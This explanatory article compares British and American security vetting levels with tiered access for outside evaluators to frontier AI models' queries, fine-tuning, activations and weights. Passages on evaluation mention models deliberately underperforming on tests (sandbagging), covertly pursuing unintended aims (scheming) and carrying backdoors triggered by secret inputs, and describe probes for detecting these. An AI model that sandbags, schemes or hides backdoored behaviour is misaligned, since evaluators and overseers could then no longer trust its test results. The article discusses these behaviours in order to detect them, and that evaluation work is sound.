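# Government security vetting levels as a model for tiered access to AI models

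## Security vetting, and the kinds of access to an AI model

In security vetting, a government checks a person's identity, history and ties before, and sometimes during, their time in a position of trust. The checks go deeper for posts in which a person could do more damage. A junior official in a British ministry proves who they are and where they have worked. An official who regularly handles the most secret papers also answers an investigator's questions about their money and private life, and the investigator interviews people who know them.

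Companies that build AI models, like governments that grant security clearances, must decide how closely to vet people before giving them access. Suppose a university researcher asks a laboratory for access to the internals of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, to find out whether it has dangerous abilities that ordinary testing misses. The laboratory could confirm that she works where she claims to work. It could also search her criminal and financial records, or interview her former colleagues as a government investigator would. How much it should find out depends on what she could do with the access and on what other safeguards are in place.

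### How governments vet people

The UK's vetting levels and the US's investigation tiers follow much the same sequence, which starts with the post. According to the UK government's *National security vetting* guidance, the department responsible for a post decides which clearance its holder needs. Under *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, a rule in the US government's online code of regulations (the eCFR), the head of each agency places national security posts at one of three sensitivity levels, based on how much damage the holder could do.

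Britain's higher vetting levels cover people who handle secret papers and anyone else who could "directly or indirectly bring about the same degree of damage". This wording makes the comparison with AI plausible, because a commercial model is not normally classified, but a person who copied or altered one might do serious harm.

The sponsor is the body that needs the person cleared and asks for the vetting. Individuals cannot apply on their own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023), the US government will not request or pay for an investigation until it has offered someone a post that requires one. Sponsorship therefore ties each investigation to a particular job.

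Investigators then gather information. The vetting depth is how much they gather, from identity documents alone to interviews with the person and those who know them. For the Security Check, a middle British level, officials look at criminal records, credit history and the files of the Security Service, the domestic intelligence agency. At higher levels they ask about spending, health where it bears on security, and anything private that somebody might use against the applicant, according to *Vetting explained* by United Kingdom Security Vetting (UKSV), the Cabinet Office unit that runs the process. Many of these questions are about ways to put pressure on an applicant, since someone with a spotless record may still have debts or relatives that a hostile state could exploit.

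Adjudication is the decision, based on the investigation, whether to trust a person with the access. The US standard places the burden on the applicant. Executive Order 12968, the 1995 presidential order on access to classified information, requires a history that "affirmatively indicates" loyalty, trustworthiness and sound judgement, among other qualities, so an empty file is not enough. Agencies may make limited exceptions for non-citizens with special expertise, but only if investigators can properly investigate the previous ten years of the person's life.

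A favourable decision produces a security clearance, which makes its holder eligible for access but does not by itself grant it. The text of the order in the Federal Register (1995) also requires a signed nondisclosure agreement and a demonstrated need to know, meaning that the person's work requires that particular information. A laboratory could similarly decide that the researcher is trustworthy and still limit her to the one model, and the parts of that model, that her project requires.

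Approval also goes out of date, so British departments formally review clearances at fixed intervals, and the official who owns the risk may order a review sooner. That official may also issue shorter clearances to groups such as military reservists and subcontractors, because they are supervised less closely day to day. Outside researchers are in a similar position to subcontractors, because the laboratory sees far less of them than of its own staff. US agencies reinvestigate people periodically and now also monitor records while they are in post.

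### Four kinds of access to a model

Query access only lets someone send a model inputs and read its outputs, as any chatbot user does. Some important research needs little more. For example, the evaluation organisation METR measures how far a model can carry out substantial general-purpose tasks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists this work among the main kinds of outside testing. The paper, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, draws on 39 experts and had Google's support.

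An evaluator's query access can be much more sensitive than a customer's. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company may let evaluators question a version of its model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and may switch off the filters that screen inputs and outputs. The evaluator still sees only text, but the text may include answers that the public version would withhold.

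Fine-tuning access is permission to train a model further on one's own data, often without receiving the weights. The researcher supplies examples, the company runs the training on its own machines, and the researcher then queries the altered model. One use is to improve a model's performance in languages with little training text. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) point out in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that restricting fine-tuning might most harm the people who depend on those languages.

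Activations are the intermediate values a model computes while processing an input. Each layer of the network turns the text into long lists of numbers and passes them to the next layer, and researchers read those numbers to study how the model works. For example, researchers need activations to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the internal pattern that accompanies sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues say such probes may help detect it.

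Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the company's permission. Researchers testing whether safety training has removed a dangerous ability or only hidden it may need to change the weights directly and see whether the ability returns. According to Charnock and colleagues, this can expose capabilities that tests on inputs and outputs miss.

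A researcher can work on a model's weights without possessing them. The company can run her experiments through an interface that keeps the weights on its own servers, or invite her to work on its premises. Evaluators call full access to a model's internals "white-box" access and query access "black-box" access, but white-box access may or may not include a copy of the weights. Whether it does is among the most important facts for vetting a request. The same ambiguity applies to AL3, the top level of a three-step scale that Charnock and colleagues propose for outside evaluators.

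### Who asks for deep access, and why

Company staff are the largest group with a routine need for privileged access to AI models, since they train and run them. Outside the companies, requests come from contracted evaluators, academics and government testers. Among the evaluators, Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend, and the company Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary testing agreements with developers.

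These groups have been vetted to very different degrees. Employees have passed whatever screening their employer uses, while an academic may have passed none that the laboratory can see. Working for a government body does not guarantee vetting either. AISI, for example, tells job applicants that vetting requirements vary by role and that some roles need none.

Evaluators complain that they can miss dangerous behaviour when they have only query access. Nobody can try every possible input, so the result depends on which prompts the tester thinks of. Rare behaviour is hard to catch even with the right prompt. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who asks 1,000 times has roughly a nine in ten chance of never seeing it. A tester who can read the probabilities the model assigns to each fragment of text can estimate the likelihood of that answer directly, with far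 fewer attempts.

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because its training makes it refuse, or because it is deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). Testing a version without refusal training helps to distinguish inability from refusal, and the model's written reasoning sometimes provides further evidence. Brief fine-tuning can bring out behaviour that prompts did not, which gives a better estimate of the most the model can do. Some faults, such as a backdoor that makes a model misbehave only on a secret trigger, are very hard to find from outputs alone.

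This case is methodologically sound, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The demonstrations that full internal access finds more come from models whose weights anyone can download. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet piloted such access on closed models, so how much it would add there, beyond good query access with the safeguards off, was still an estimate. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to give outside evaluators appropriate access. Under the code, "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what this means in practice.

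### What "proportionate" means

A check is proportionate when its expected reduction in harm justifies its cost, delay and intrusion, given the other safeguards in place. The expected reduction is a product of three quantities:

*p* × *q* × *H*

Here *p* is the chance that an applicant would misuse the access, *q* is the chance that the check would reveal this in time, and *H* is the harm that the other safeguards would not prevent. To use invented figures, if one applicant in 1,000 would misuse the access and a check catches one such person in four, the laboratory prevents one misuse for every 4,000 people it checks. If each check costs £2,000 in fees, staff time and lost weeks, *H* must be more than £8 million for the checks to be worth their cost.

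The sum leaves out one benefit of checking, deterrence, and one harm, which is that a long process discourages or wrongly rejects honest researchers. It shows why the same check can suit one request and not another. If the researcher works through a monitored interface and never receives the weights, *H* falls, and a check that is justified for someone taking a copy may no longer be. No one can yet estimate these quantities with much confidence. Kembery and colleagues found that evidence on the risks and benefits of different kinds of access was generally lacking, and warned that excessive caution could delay safety research at a critical time.

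Vetting delays matter more for model evaluators than for most government posts. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and even the European code treats 20 working days as adequate for most evaluations. A check that takes months therefore has to start before the model is ready. Unless the laboratory approves evaluators in advance and then decides need to know separately for each model, they will miss the evaluation even if they pass.

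Governments make similar trade-offs. According to the Congressional Research Service, the heads of US Defense Department components may grant access despite a problem that would normally rule it out, but only when the benefit outweighs the security concern. UKSV uses "proportionate" more narrowly, to describe how it gathers information from applicants.

### Copying the principle or copying the levels

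The proposal to vet people for AI access "as governments do" combines two independent ideas. The first is graded vetting, the principle that an organisation should learn more about a person before granting access that allows more damage. The second is to use the actual government levels, such as the British Security Check or Developed Vetting, with their fixed lists of checks and rules on who may apply. A laboratory could follow the principle but design its own checks. It could also use government clearances without following the principle, by requiring the same clearance for people with query access as for people who hold the weights.

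Discussions of AI security do not always distinguish a state clearance from a company's own approval. Hurel and colleagues recommend "Tiered access to evaluators depending on clearance or scope of evaluation", where "clearance" could mean either.

Government vetting levels come with conditions that have little to do with AI. The checks rely on records that only the state holds, and applicants need a sponsor. US clearances generally go only to citizens. In Britain, AISI tells applicants that the Counter Terrorist Check and the Security Check usually require at least two years of recent UK residency and Developed Vetting at least ten, although the institute can hire people of almost any nationality into its technical roles.

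If the researcher who asked for the model's internals moved to Britain last year, she would probably not yet qualify for even the Counter Terrorist Check, however harmless her request. A laboratory applying the principle with its own checks could write to her previous university, confirm her identity and project, and let her read activations on its servers while it monitored what she did.

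## The United Kingdom's levels, from the baseline check to Developed Vetting

Britain has five main clearances, according to *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, UK Security Vetting's guidance for applicants: the Accreditation Check, the Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), Level 1B, the Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). Below them is the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), which employers carry out themselves. SC and DV also have enhanced forms for a small number of posts.

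The levels partly follow the classification of government papers. According to the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting*, OFFICIAL covers most government information, and losing it would do moderate damage at most. Losing SECRET material could endanger someone's life or harm the country's security, while losing TOP SECRET material could lead to deaths or do far more serious harm. Departments also vet people who will never read a classified paper but will work near a threatened public figure, on an airfield or with nuclear material.

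The table lists the main terms, mostly from the UK government's guidance on clearance levels. The residence figures for CTC, SC and DV are the ones AISI gives its job applicants.

| Level | Access that calls for it | What the check adds | Who carries it out | UK residence usually expected | Formal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSS (not a clearance) | Any government assets; OFFICIAL papers | Identity, right to work, three years' employment history, unspent convictions | Employer or its supplier | No fixed minimum; evidence needed for six months or more abroad in the past three years | None listed |
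| Accreditation Check | Unescorted access to restricted areas of airports; some aviation security work | Five years of work, study and gaps; unspent convictions; government records | Partly the employer, airport or airline | None listed; five years of history | Up to 5 years, or 12 months if the sponsor stops supplying data |
| CTC and Level 1B | Threatened public figures or sites; material useful to terrorists | Security questionnaire, personnel files, spent convictions, Security Service records | UKSV, after the employer's BPSS | At least two years | 10 years; 5 for some contractors |
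| SC | Regular SECRET; occasional supervised TOP SECRET | Credit and financial history | UKSV | At least two years | 10 years; 7 for some contractors |
| Enhanced SC | SECRET codeword material, certain information systems, exposed overseas posts | Interview, full review of finances, internet questionnaire | UKSV | None listed | None listed |
| DV | Frequent TOP SECRET; any TOP SECRET codeword material; the most sensitive nuclear material | Interview, full review of finances, interviews with referees | UKSV | At least ten years | 7 years |
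| Enhanced DV | A very small number of agreed posts | Questions on family and travel, interview with a supervisor | UKSV | None listed | None listed |

Codeword material carries a restriction in addition to its classification. Contractors have shorter reviews if their companies lack a Facility Security Clearance, the government's approval to hold classified material on company premises.

The residence periods are a guide. The Cabinet Office's *HMG Personnel Security Controls* (2018) set them at three to ten years, depending on the level, but did not automatically bar people who had lived in the UK for less time. Officials have to judge whether there is enough of a British record to check.

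A hypothetical example shows what each level would reveal. Daniel, a database engineer who has always lived in Britain, takes a series of jobs that each require a deeper check than the last.

### The baseline check: an employer's questions

Daniel first applies to a company that maintains a ministry's computer systems. Once he accepts a provisional offer, the company carries out the checks in the *UK Government Baseline Personnel Security Standard* (BPSS, 2024). It must confirm his identity and right to work in Britain, verify at least three years of his employment or study, and obtain a record of any unspent convictions. A conviction becomes spent after a set period without reoffending, and employers must then disregard it for most jobs.

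The company may verify Daniel's employment through the tax authority's payroll records. These show a job that he left off his CV because he was fired from it. The company can ask him to explain, then either hire him and manage the risk or withdraw the offer.

The baseline check is meant to catch identity fraud, illegal working and invented job histories. If Daniel passes, he may see OFFICIAL papers and, in exceptional cases, SECRET material under supervision and with written authorisation from the security team. Passing does not give him a security clearance, and UKSV is not involved. The employer may outsource the whole check, including the decision. Private companies already make similar checks on new staff, so this is the easiest part of the system for an AI company to copy.

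### Airports and terrorism

The Accreditation Check is a separate route for aviation and does not require the BPSS first. If Daniel applied to work in the restricted area of an airport, the check would cover at least the past five years and would not include his relatives or associates. His clearance could last five years if his sponsor kept supplying the data that aviation security rules require. Otherwise it would last 12 months.

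Daniel instead takes a job maintaining systems in Parliament. According to the Institute for Government, all parliamentary staff need a CTC because they can move freely around the estate. He fills in a security questionnaire, and UKSV checks Security Service files and police records, including spent and unspent convictions. His department checks its own records on him, which might include staff reports, sick leave and past security breaches.

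The checks reveal that Daniel has a spent conviction for theft from when he was 19, and that the Security Service holds a record on his flatmate, who once raised money for a banned organisation. Checks may extend to people an applicant names on the questionnaire, who under Cabinet Office policy can include partners, recent former partners, parents and people who share the applicant's home. Neither fact rules Daniel out. The Security Service advises the sponsor on how much its record on the flatmate matters, and an officer may interview Daniel if a concern remains.

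A CTC controls access to people and places that terrorists might attack, and to material they might find useful. According to the Cabinet Office policy, it is "not designed to manage access to sensitive information". So Daniel is no more entitled to read secret papers than a colleague with only the BPSS, although he has passed more checks.

In the government's guidance, Level 1B has the same triggers, checks and review dates as the CTC. UKSV introduced Level 1B on 31 October 2022 as part of a reform of the vetting system.

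### The Security Check: money

Daniel next joins a defence project where he will regularly handle SECRET documents, so he needs an SC, the most widely held clearance. The SC routinely adds a check with a credit reference agency, which shows that he has defaulted on two loans.

UKSV may then ask him to complete a financial questionnaire covering what he owns, owes, earns and spends, both alone and jointly with a partner. UKSV reviews his finances because someone in serious financial difficulty might accept a bribe. A mortgage or student loan that he can afford would not count against him. Where necessary, officials may also check other countries' criminal and security records.

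Officials interview SC applicants only in exceptional cases, usually about a particular concern, so the check relies mainly on existing records and what the applicant declares. If Daniel had also borrowed cash from a friend, the agency would have no record of it.

Enhanced SC is a level between SC and DV. It covers a few posts, such as overseas jobs that expose the holder to a significant threat of espionage. Every applicant has a detailed interview and a full review of their finances, and completes a questionnaire about their internet use. The listed checks do not include interviews with referees.

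### Developed Vetting: interviews

When Daniel moves to a job with frequent, uncontrolled access to TOP SECRET material, he needs Developed Vetting. A trained officer interviews him, usually by video and for about three hours. Before the interview, he supplies three months of bank and card statements, as well as documents about his loans, mortgage, pay and savings.

The interview covers the applicant's whole life. According to the Cabinet Office policy, he should expect questions about his family, health, sex life, drinking, drugs, money, foreign travel and general political views, but not about which party he supports. Officers may also contact his doctor. He names referees who between them have known him for much of his life, and officers interview them to verify and complete his account.

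Daniel's bank statements show regular payments to a betting site. He admits in the interview that a foreign businessman has lent him money and paid for a holiday. A referee says that Daniel talks about work when he drinks. A Security Check (SC) could easily have missed all three facts, because none of them would normally appear in a criminal or credit record.

Assessors weigh how serious Daniel's conduct was, how often it happened, whether anyone could use it to pressure him, and whether he has been open about it. If he had hidden the loan, he could have lost the clearance for lying, even if the loan itself would not have disqualified him.

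For enhanced DV, officers also interview the applicant's supervisor and ask further questions about family and travel. Only a few sponsors can request it, and they need prior agreement from UKSV and the Cabinet Office.

### Different levels, different risks

Each level mostly keeps the checks from the level below and adds checks for a different kind of risk. The baseline check mainly establishes who Daniel is and whether his account of his career is true. At the Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC), officials look for links to terrorism, and at the Security Check (SC) they also examine his finances. They routinely ask him and the people who know him about his private life only at Developed Vetting (DV).

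An organisation that relies on someone's clearance has to know which level it is. If a laboratory learned only that Daniel "had UK clearance", it could not tell whether anyone had looked at his debts or his private life, because a CTC does not routinely cover either.

Vetting is weaker at detecting carelessness, whatever the level. Officials can find evidence of it in personnel files from CTC upwards, and referees may mention it at DV, but none of the listed checks tests how an applicant handles sensitive data. According to the Institute for Government, vetting is also not designed to spare the government embarrassment or to take an ethical view of private conduct.

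### Review while in post

The Cabinet Office policy describes the checks as a "snapshot" and relies on managers to monitor clearance holders afterwards. Holders must report changes such as a marriage, a new partner or a conviction. Those in more sensitive posts may also complete an annual security appraisal, which their line manager comments on. Officials can also recheck records from time to time.

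At the formal review, the holder answers the security questionnaire again. A DV renewal repeats the mandatory checks, including the interview and the review of finances, but may leave out the referees. The sponsor owns the clearance and must tell UKSV when the holder leaves or no longer needs it. Another department may accept an existing clearance or review it first.

Between reviews, vetting depends heavily on what people report. If Daniel began gambling two years after his SC, up to eight years might pass before the next formal review, unless he or a colleague reported it or officials rechecked his records. The United States now uses automated record checks to shorten that gap.

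### Who makes the decision

UK Security Vetting (UKSV) collects the information but does not always decide the case. The 2018 policy left every decision to the department or police force that needed the clearance. UKSV's later guidance for applicants lists three possible decision-makers: UKSV itself, the department or police force concerned, or a security unit acting for several departments.

Assessors have no fixed pass mark and weigh favourable and unfavourable information against the demands of the post. An MP's question in UK Parliament's *Lord Mandelson* (2026) lists five outcomes from the official DV guidance: clearance, clearance with aftercare, clearance with caveats or restrictions, refusal, and refusal leading to a review. Aftercare means continued attention to a concern after the person starts work.

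Existing staff and contractors can appeal a refusal internally and then to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, an independent body chaired by a senior judge. The panel's recommendations are advisory. External job applicants have no such appeal, and officials need not tell them why they failed.

Courts give the panel's view considerable weight. Solicitors Journal's *JK v LM* describes the case of a foreign national working for a government contractor who was refused clearance. He claimed that the refusal was discriminatory and that officials had given ten different versions of their reasons. In a 51-page decision, the panel recommended that the refusal stand. In September 2026 the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that an employment judge could take the panel's findings into account when assessing his prospects. He had kept his job but could not do the work that required clearance.

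### A clearance granted against advice

In one documented case, the Foreign Office departed from UKSV's advice when it granted Peter Mandelson DV clearance before he became ambassador to the United States in February 2025. The government had announced his appointment before his DV took place, which was unusual, according to *In Westminster, all eyes are on Olly Robbins* (Rea, 2026).

UKSV's advice on Peter Mandelson became public in April 2026. According to an official's account of a meeting on 15 April, described in Solicitors Journal's *Peter Mandelson’s vetting decision raises concerns*, UKSV had recommended against DV and the Foreign Office had used its discretion to grant it. Nation.Cymru's *‘Unacceptable’ to overrule Mandelson vetting recommendation* (2026) reports that the minister Darren Jones publicly confirmed that the department had overruled the recommendation.

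Olly Robbins, the Foreign Office's most senior official at the time of the decision, gave MPs a milder account. He said UKSV had considered the case "borderline" and was leaning towards recommending refusal, according to The Irish Times' *Senior official says Downing St put pressure on him* (2026). He was told this orally and never saw the written report. He also said the Foreign Office had judged the risks manageable, PoliticsHome reported.

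Robbins also objected to the word "overruled". According to Civil Service World's *Robbins*, he said that UKSV made findings and a recommendation, and that the Foreign Office's own security team granted or denied the clearance. The department later told MPs in a letter that UKSV's report recorded "high concern", according to a summary in Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Interim Permanent Under-Secretary at the FCDO* (2026). The accounts differ on how firm the advice was, but they agree that it was unfavourable and that the Foreign Office made the final decision.

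In September 2025, before any of this was public, the Foreign Secretary told MPs that the vetting met the usual standard and ended with the department granting DV. That was accurate but did not reveal the adverse advice. Anyone relying on another body's clearance faces the same problem, since the result does not show how close the decision was.

The conditions on the clearance are also hard to trace. In *The appointment of Peter Mandelson as British Ambassador to the United States* (2026), the Foreign Affairs Committee found no audit trail for the decision and "no evidence" of what the risk-reduction measures had been. Its chair, Emily Thornberry, was still asking in November which meetings and information officials had kept from Mandelson, according to the committee's *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers* (2026). An organisation that clears someone subject to restrictions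 needs to record those restrictions, or nobody can check whether they worked.

Robbins lost his job over the affair. Jones suspended the right of the Foreign Office and a "small number" of other organisations to overrule UKSV, and ordered a review of how often they had done so. According to Elliott, in *Peter Mandelson failed security vetting before US role*, departments almost always follow UKSV's recommendations, so the case shows what the rules allowed but isn't evidence of common practice.

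A second, less noticed way around the usual order is the "Fit and Proper Person" exemption, which Mandelson held before his clearance came through, according to Beyond the Vote's summary. When an MP asked how many people without the necessary clearance had received such an exemption in 2025, the government declined to comment on security matters, according to UK Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026).

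### Time, volume, cost and refusals

The most recent detailed official figures on speed are several years old. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023), UKSV aimed to complete CTC and SC cases in 25 days, new DV cases in 95 days and DV renewals in 200 days. It often missed these targets during 2022:

| Type of case | Target | Performance in 2022 |
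|---|---|---|
| CTC and SC | 25 days | 15% on time in September, 36% in November |
| New DV | 95 days | 7% on time in April, 54% in November |
| DV renewal | 200 days | 255 days on average in November |

UKSV sped up new DV cases partly by putting them ahead of renewals. Between April and November 2022, it completed 49% more DV clearances and 12% more CTC and SC clearances than in the same months of 2021, according to Sims, who reported on the audit for *Security Matters*. Putting new cases first left some existing holders waiting longer for a fresh check, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned in 2023 that late DV reviews increased risk.

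Ministers say the delays are over. UKSV has met its targets for every type of clearance since April 2024, according to a ministerial answer in *Government Departments* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records. Outsiders cannot easily check this. The minister Dan Jarvis told an MP in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2026) that UKSV regularly reviews the targets with its customers and that the government does not disclose detailed performance data.

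Some cases can be slow even when the target is met. The Institute for Government says DV can take more than six months.

Refusals are even harder to count. In April 2026 an MP asked how many DV applicants UKSV had assessed in 2025 as approved, approved with risk management, or denied. Jarvis replied by describing how UKSV works with departments to balance operational needs against security (Parallel Parliament, *Cabinet Office*, 2026). Elliott reported that outright denial is understood to be rare. A low refusal rate would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that most applicants are suitable, that doubtful ones never apply, or that the checks miss them.

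The government's guidance does not list a price for any level, but the work involved gives some idea of how the cost rises. A straightforward SC needs a questionnaire and several record searches, while each DV also requires a trained officer to examine the applicant's finances, interview them at length and question referees.

### The move to numbered levels

Level 1B was an early step in a wider reform, but the other clearances on the government's list still have their old names. UKSV launched its Vetting Reform Programme in 2019 and, by early 2023, did not expect to complete the reforms before 2024–25, according to Sims. The National Audit Office found that UKSV was still using a computer system it had wanted to abandon in 2018 and was 68 full-time digital staff short.

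UKSV has since stabilised its service, according to a November 2025 answer in Parallel Parliament's *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2025). The answer concerns speed and reliability and does not show that the new levels are in place. An MP's question that month still referred to the CTC, SC and DV. After the Mandelson case, the Cabinet Office's *Ministers order overhaul of Whitehall standards regime* announced a government review of the whole vetting system.

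## The United States' five investigation tiers and the move to three

In the United States, an agency decides how deeply to investigate someone by rating the position, regardless of who fills it, on two scales. Risk measures the harm the holder could do to the public's trust in government, and sensitivity measures the damage the holder could do to national security. The two ratings together determine the tier of investigation.

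### Rating the post

A post's risk can be low, moderate or high. Sensitivity also has three grades, according to the government fact sheet *Personnel Vetting Basics*. Someone in a noncritical-sensitive post could do significant or serious damage to national security, someone in a critical-sensitive post could do exceptionally grave damage, and someone in a special-sensitive post could do inestimable damage. Posts in the top two grades automatically count as high risk. Posts with no effect on national security are non-sensitive and can have any risk rating.

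A systems administrator at an agency that pays welfare benefits might never see a classified document, but could divert payments or copy the records of millions of people. The agency would probably rate the post non-sensitive and high risk, which means a Tier 4 investigation. An administrator of a military database containing Secret files would probably hold a noncritical-sensitive, moderate-risk post, which means Tier 3.

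In March 2026, Joe Knouff, an official at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, told agencies to check their ratings. Knouff (2026) explains in *Streamlining Vetting Processes in Support of the Merit Hiring Plan* that a rating that is too low leaves an agency with someone it has not vetted deeply enough, while one that is too high wastes money and investigators' time.

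### What investigators check at each tier

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) conducts more than 95% of federal background investigations, according to *The Personnel Vetting Process* by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, a guide from the research organisation RAND. The posts and forms in the table come from DCSA's *Case Types & Forms*. "SF" stands for Standard Form, the questionnaire the applicant completes.

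| Tier | Type of post | Form | Main checks | Access that may follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low risk, non-sensitive | SF 85 | Fingerprints, federal records, enquiries about recent work, study and any arrests | Government buildings and computer systems |
| 2 | Moderate-risk public trust | SF 85P | Similar records and credit; interview only if something raises a flag | Sensitive but unclassified information |
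| 3 | Noncritical-sensitive, moderate risk | SF 86 | Five years of police, work, study and credit records; interview only if a problem arises | Secret, Confidential, "L" |
| 4 | High-risk public trust | SF 85P | Records and credit; interviews with the applicant, employers, references and neighbours | Sensitive but unclassified information |
| 5 | Critical-sensitive or special-sensitive; noncritical-sensitive with high risk | SF 86 | Records; review of finances; interviews with the applicant, references, neighbours and former spouses | Top Secret, compartmented information, "Q", most special access programmes |

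"L" and "Q" are the Energy Department's clearances for nuclear weapons work. Compartmented information is intelligence that agencies hold in separate control systems, so even someone with a Top Secret clearance needs further approval to read it.

Police checks are more thorough than the table shows. The contractor CACI sells investigations to federal agencies, including a version of Tier 2 with an interview. According to CACI's *Authorized Federal Supply Schedule Price List* (2022), its investigators look for police records wherever the applicant has lived, worked or studied for at least six months in the past five years. They look for cases involving felonies, firearms or domestic violence regardless of when they occurred.

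Public descriptions of the upper tiers are less complete. The account of Tier 4 interviews comes from a comment on a clearance website's page, *Background Investigations*. An older federal standard, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), gives an idea of what Tier 5 involves. Investigators interviewed four references, at least two of whom they had found themselves. They also interviewed anyone the applicant had divorced in the past ten years, and used neighbours and records to confirm everywhere the applicant had lived in the past three years. References the applicant did not choose are harder to coach, and a company that only calls the names on a CV will not reach them.

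A post without access to secrets can require a deeper investigation than one with it. Elena's Tier 4 post gives her no access to secrets, but investigators interview her neighbours and former employers. For a Tier 3 post with access to Secret files, they would rely mostly on records. *Types of Background Investigations*, a guide from the consultancy DC Security Clearance Consultants, describes Tier 3 enquiries as going out by computer and letter, with no interview unless an issue arises.

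### Public trust: deep vetting without secrets

The holder of a public trust post has no access to classified information but could damage government operations or public confidence through misconduct or poor judgement. People often call the result of the vetting a "public trust clearance", as the careers website ClearanceJobs (2020) notes while quoting DCSA's guide, but it is a finding that the person is eligible for sensitive work and does not give access to classified information.

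The questions also differ, so public trust vetting can be deep without covering every part of a person's private life. Officials mainly consider whether the applicant obeys the law, follows workplace rules and is loyal to the United States. The supplementary questions on drugs, alcohol and mental health treatment are on a separate form, the SF 85P-S. An agency must get DCSA's approval to use that form and show that particular posts need the questions.

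This kind of vetting is a closer parallel for AI companies than a security clearance. Elena's agency vets her deeply because of the harm she could do to its systems and the people who rely on them, although nothing she handles is classified. An AI company could use the same reasoning for an engineer who can copy a model's weights.

An AI company could not order a Tier 4 investigation itself, because only a federal agency can request one. The company would also need to rewrite the risk scale, because the existing one measures harm to public trust in government. It would have to decide what "high risk" means for a model that could, for example, help an attacker break into computer networks.

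Some national security posts involve no classified papers. According to *Personnel Vetting Basics*, officials assess anyone who could materially affect national security, "with or without access to classified information". The government could therefore rate a post at a federal AI laboratory as sensitive and require a Tier 3 or Tier 5 investigation, even if the model was unclassified.

### Deciding whether to trust someone

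Investigators send a report to a trained adjudicator, who decides the case. For security clearances, adjudicators apply Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), the government-wide standard that the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2017. For public trust posts, they use separate rules on suitability for government work. DCSA makes 85% of the government's national security clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

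SEAD-4's 13 guidelines cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Each explains why its subject matters, then lists facts that may raise a concern and facts that may mitigate it.

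Suppose Elena applies for a post with access to Top Secret material, and her credit report shows $40,000 in overdue debts. Under the guideline on finances, a history of unpaid debts is a concern because it may show poor self-control or an unwillingness to follow rules, and because someone short of money is more likely to break the law to get it. The adjudicator then looks at how the debts arose. Elena explains that she fell behind after a divorce and a long illness, contacted her creditors, and has kept to a repayment plan for 18 months.

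Several mitigating conditions could apply, because the causes of the debts were largely beyond her control, she acted responsibly once they arose, and she is making a good-faith effort to repay. The adjudicator would want bank records and letters from the creditors, since a promise to start paying next month would count for little. If the debts came from gambling that she has not stopped, the same sum would be much harder to mitigate.

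If Elena had deliberately left the debts off her SF 86, the adjudicator would also consider the guideline on personal conduct. She might mitigate that concern by correcting the form promptly, before an investigator confronted her with the omission.

Finally, the adjudicator weighs the whole case, including Elena's age at the time, how recent the conduct was, and whether it is likely to recur or could expose her to pressure. SEAD-4 does not use a points score, and any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. Two careful adjudicators could therefore disagree about a borderline case, but each must still say which concern on the published list applied and which facts eased it.

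Software now approves some of the easy cases. According to Knouff, 34 agencies used electronic adjudication to make 102,100 favourable decisions in the 2025 fiscal year, which let staff concentrate on riskier cases. An AI company with many low-risk applicants could divide its work similarly.

### Sponsors, citizenship and moving between agencies

A government agency or a contractor with its own clearance can sponsor a US clearance. Because sponsorship depends on a job offer, an independent AI researcher could not get a clearance in advance to show a laboratory.

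Citizenship is a firmer barrier in the United States than in Britain. Exceptions for foreign specialists cover only a particular project, and only material that the United States would release to the specialist's own country. Under SEAD-4, holding a second citizenship does not by itself disqualify an American. Because AI research recruits internationally, requiring a US clearance for everyone with deep access would exclude many people before anyone had looked at their record.

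The government wants agencies to accept one another's vetting decisions, a practice it used to call reciprocity and now calls transfer of trust. In March 2026, OPM told agencies to aim to complete qualifying cases within three days. Within the Department of War, as the government now calls the Defense Department, transfers took up to two days in the spring of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The council, which leads government-wide vetting reform, does not yet have reliable figures for other departments.

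Transfers can still fail because some intelligence and law enforcement agencies require a polygraph, a medical examination or a psychological assessment on top of the investigation. Walsh and colleagues also note that one agency may refuse a risk that another considers acceptable, because their missions differ.

Until recently, the new agency also had to do extra work, which could cause delay, if an agency's records showed a favourable security decision but no suitability decision. OPM changed the rule in September 2025 so that agencies can rely on the existing decision, according to an earlier edition of the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*.

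### Three tiers in place of five

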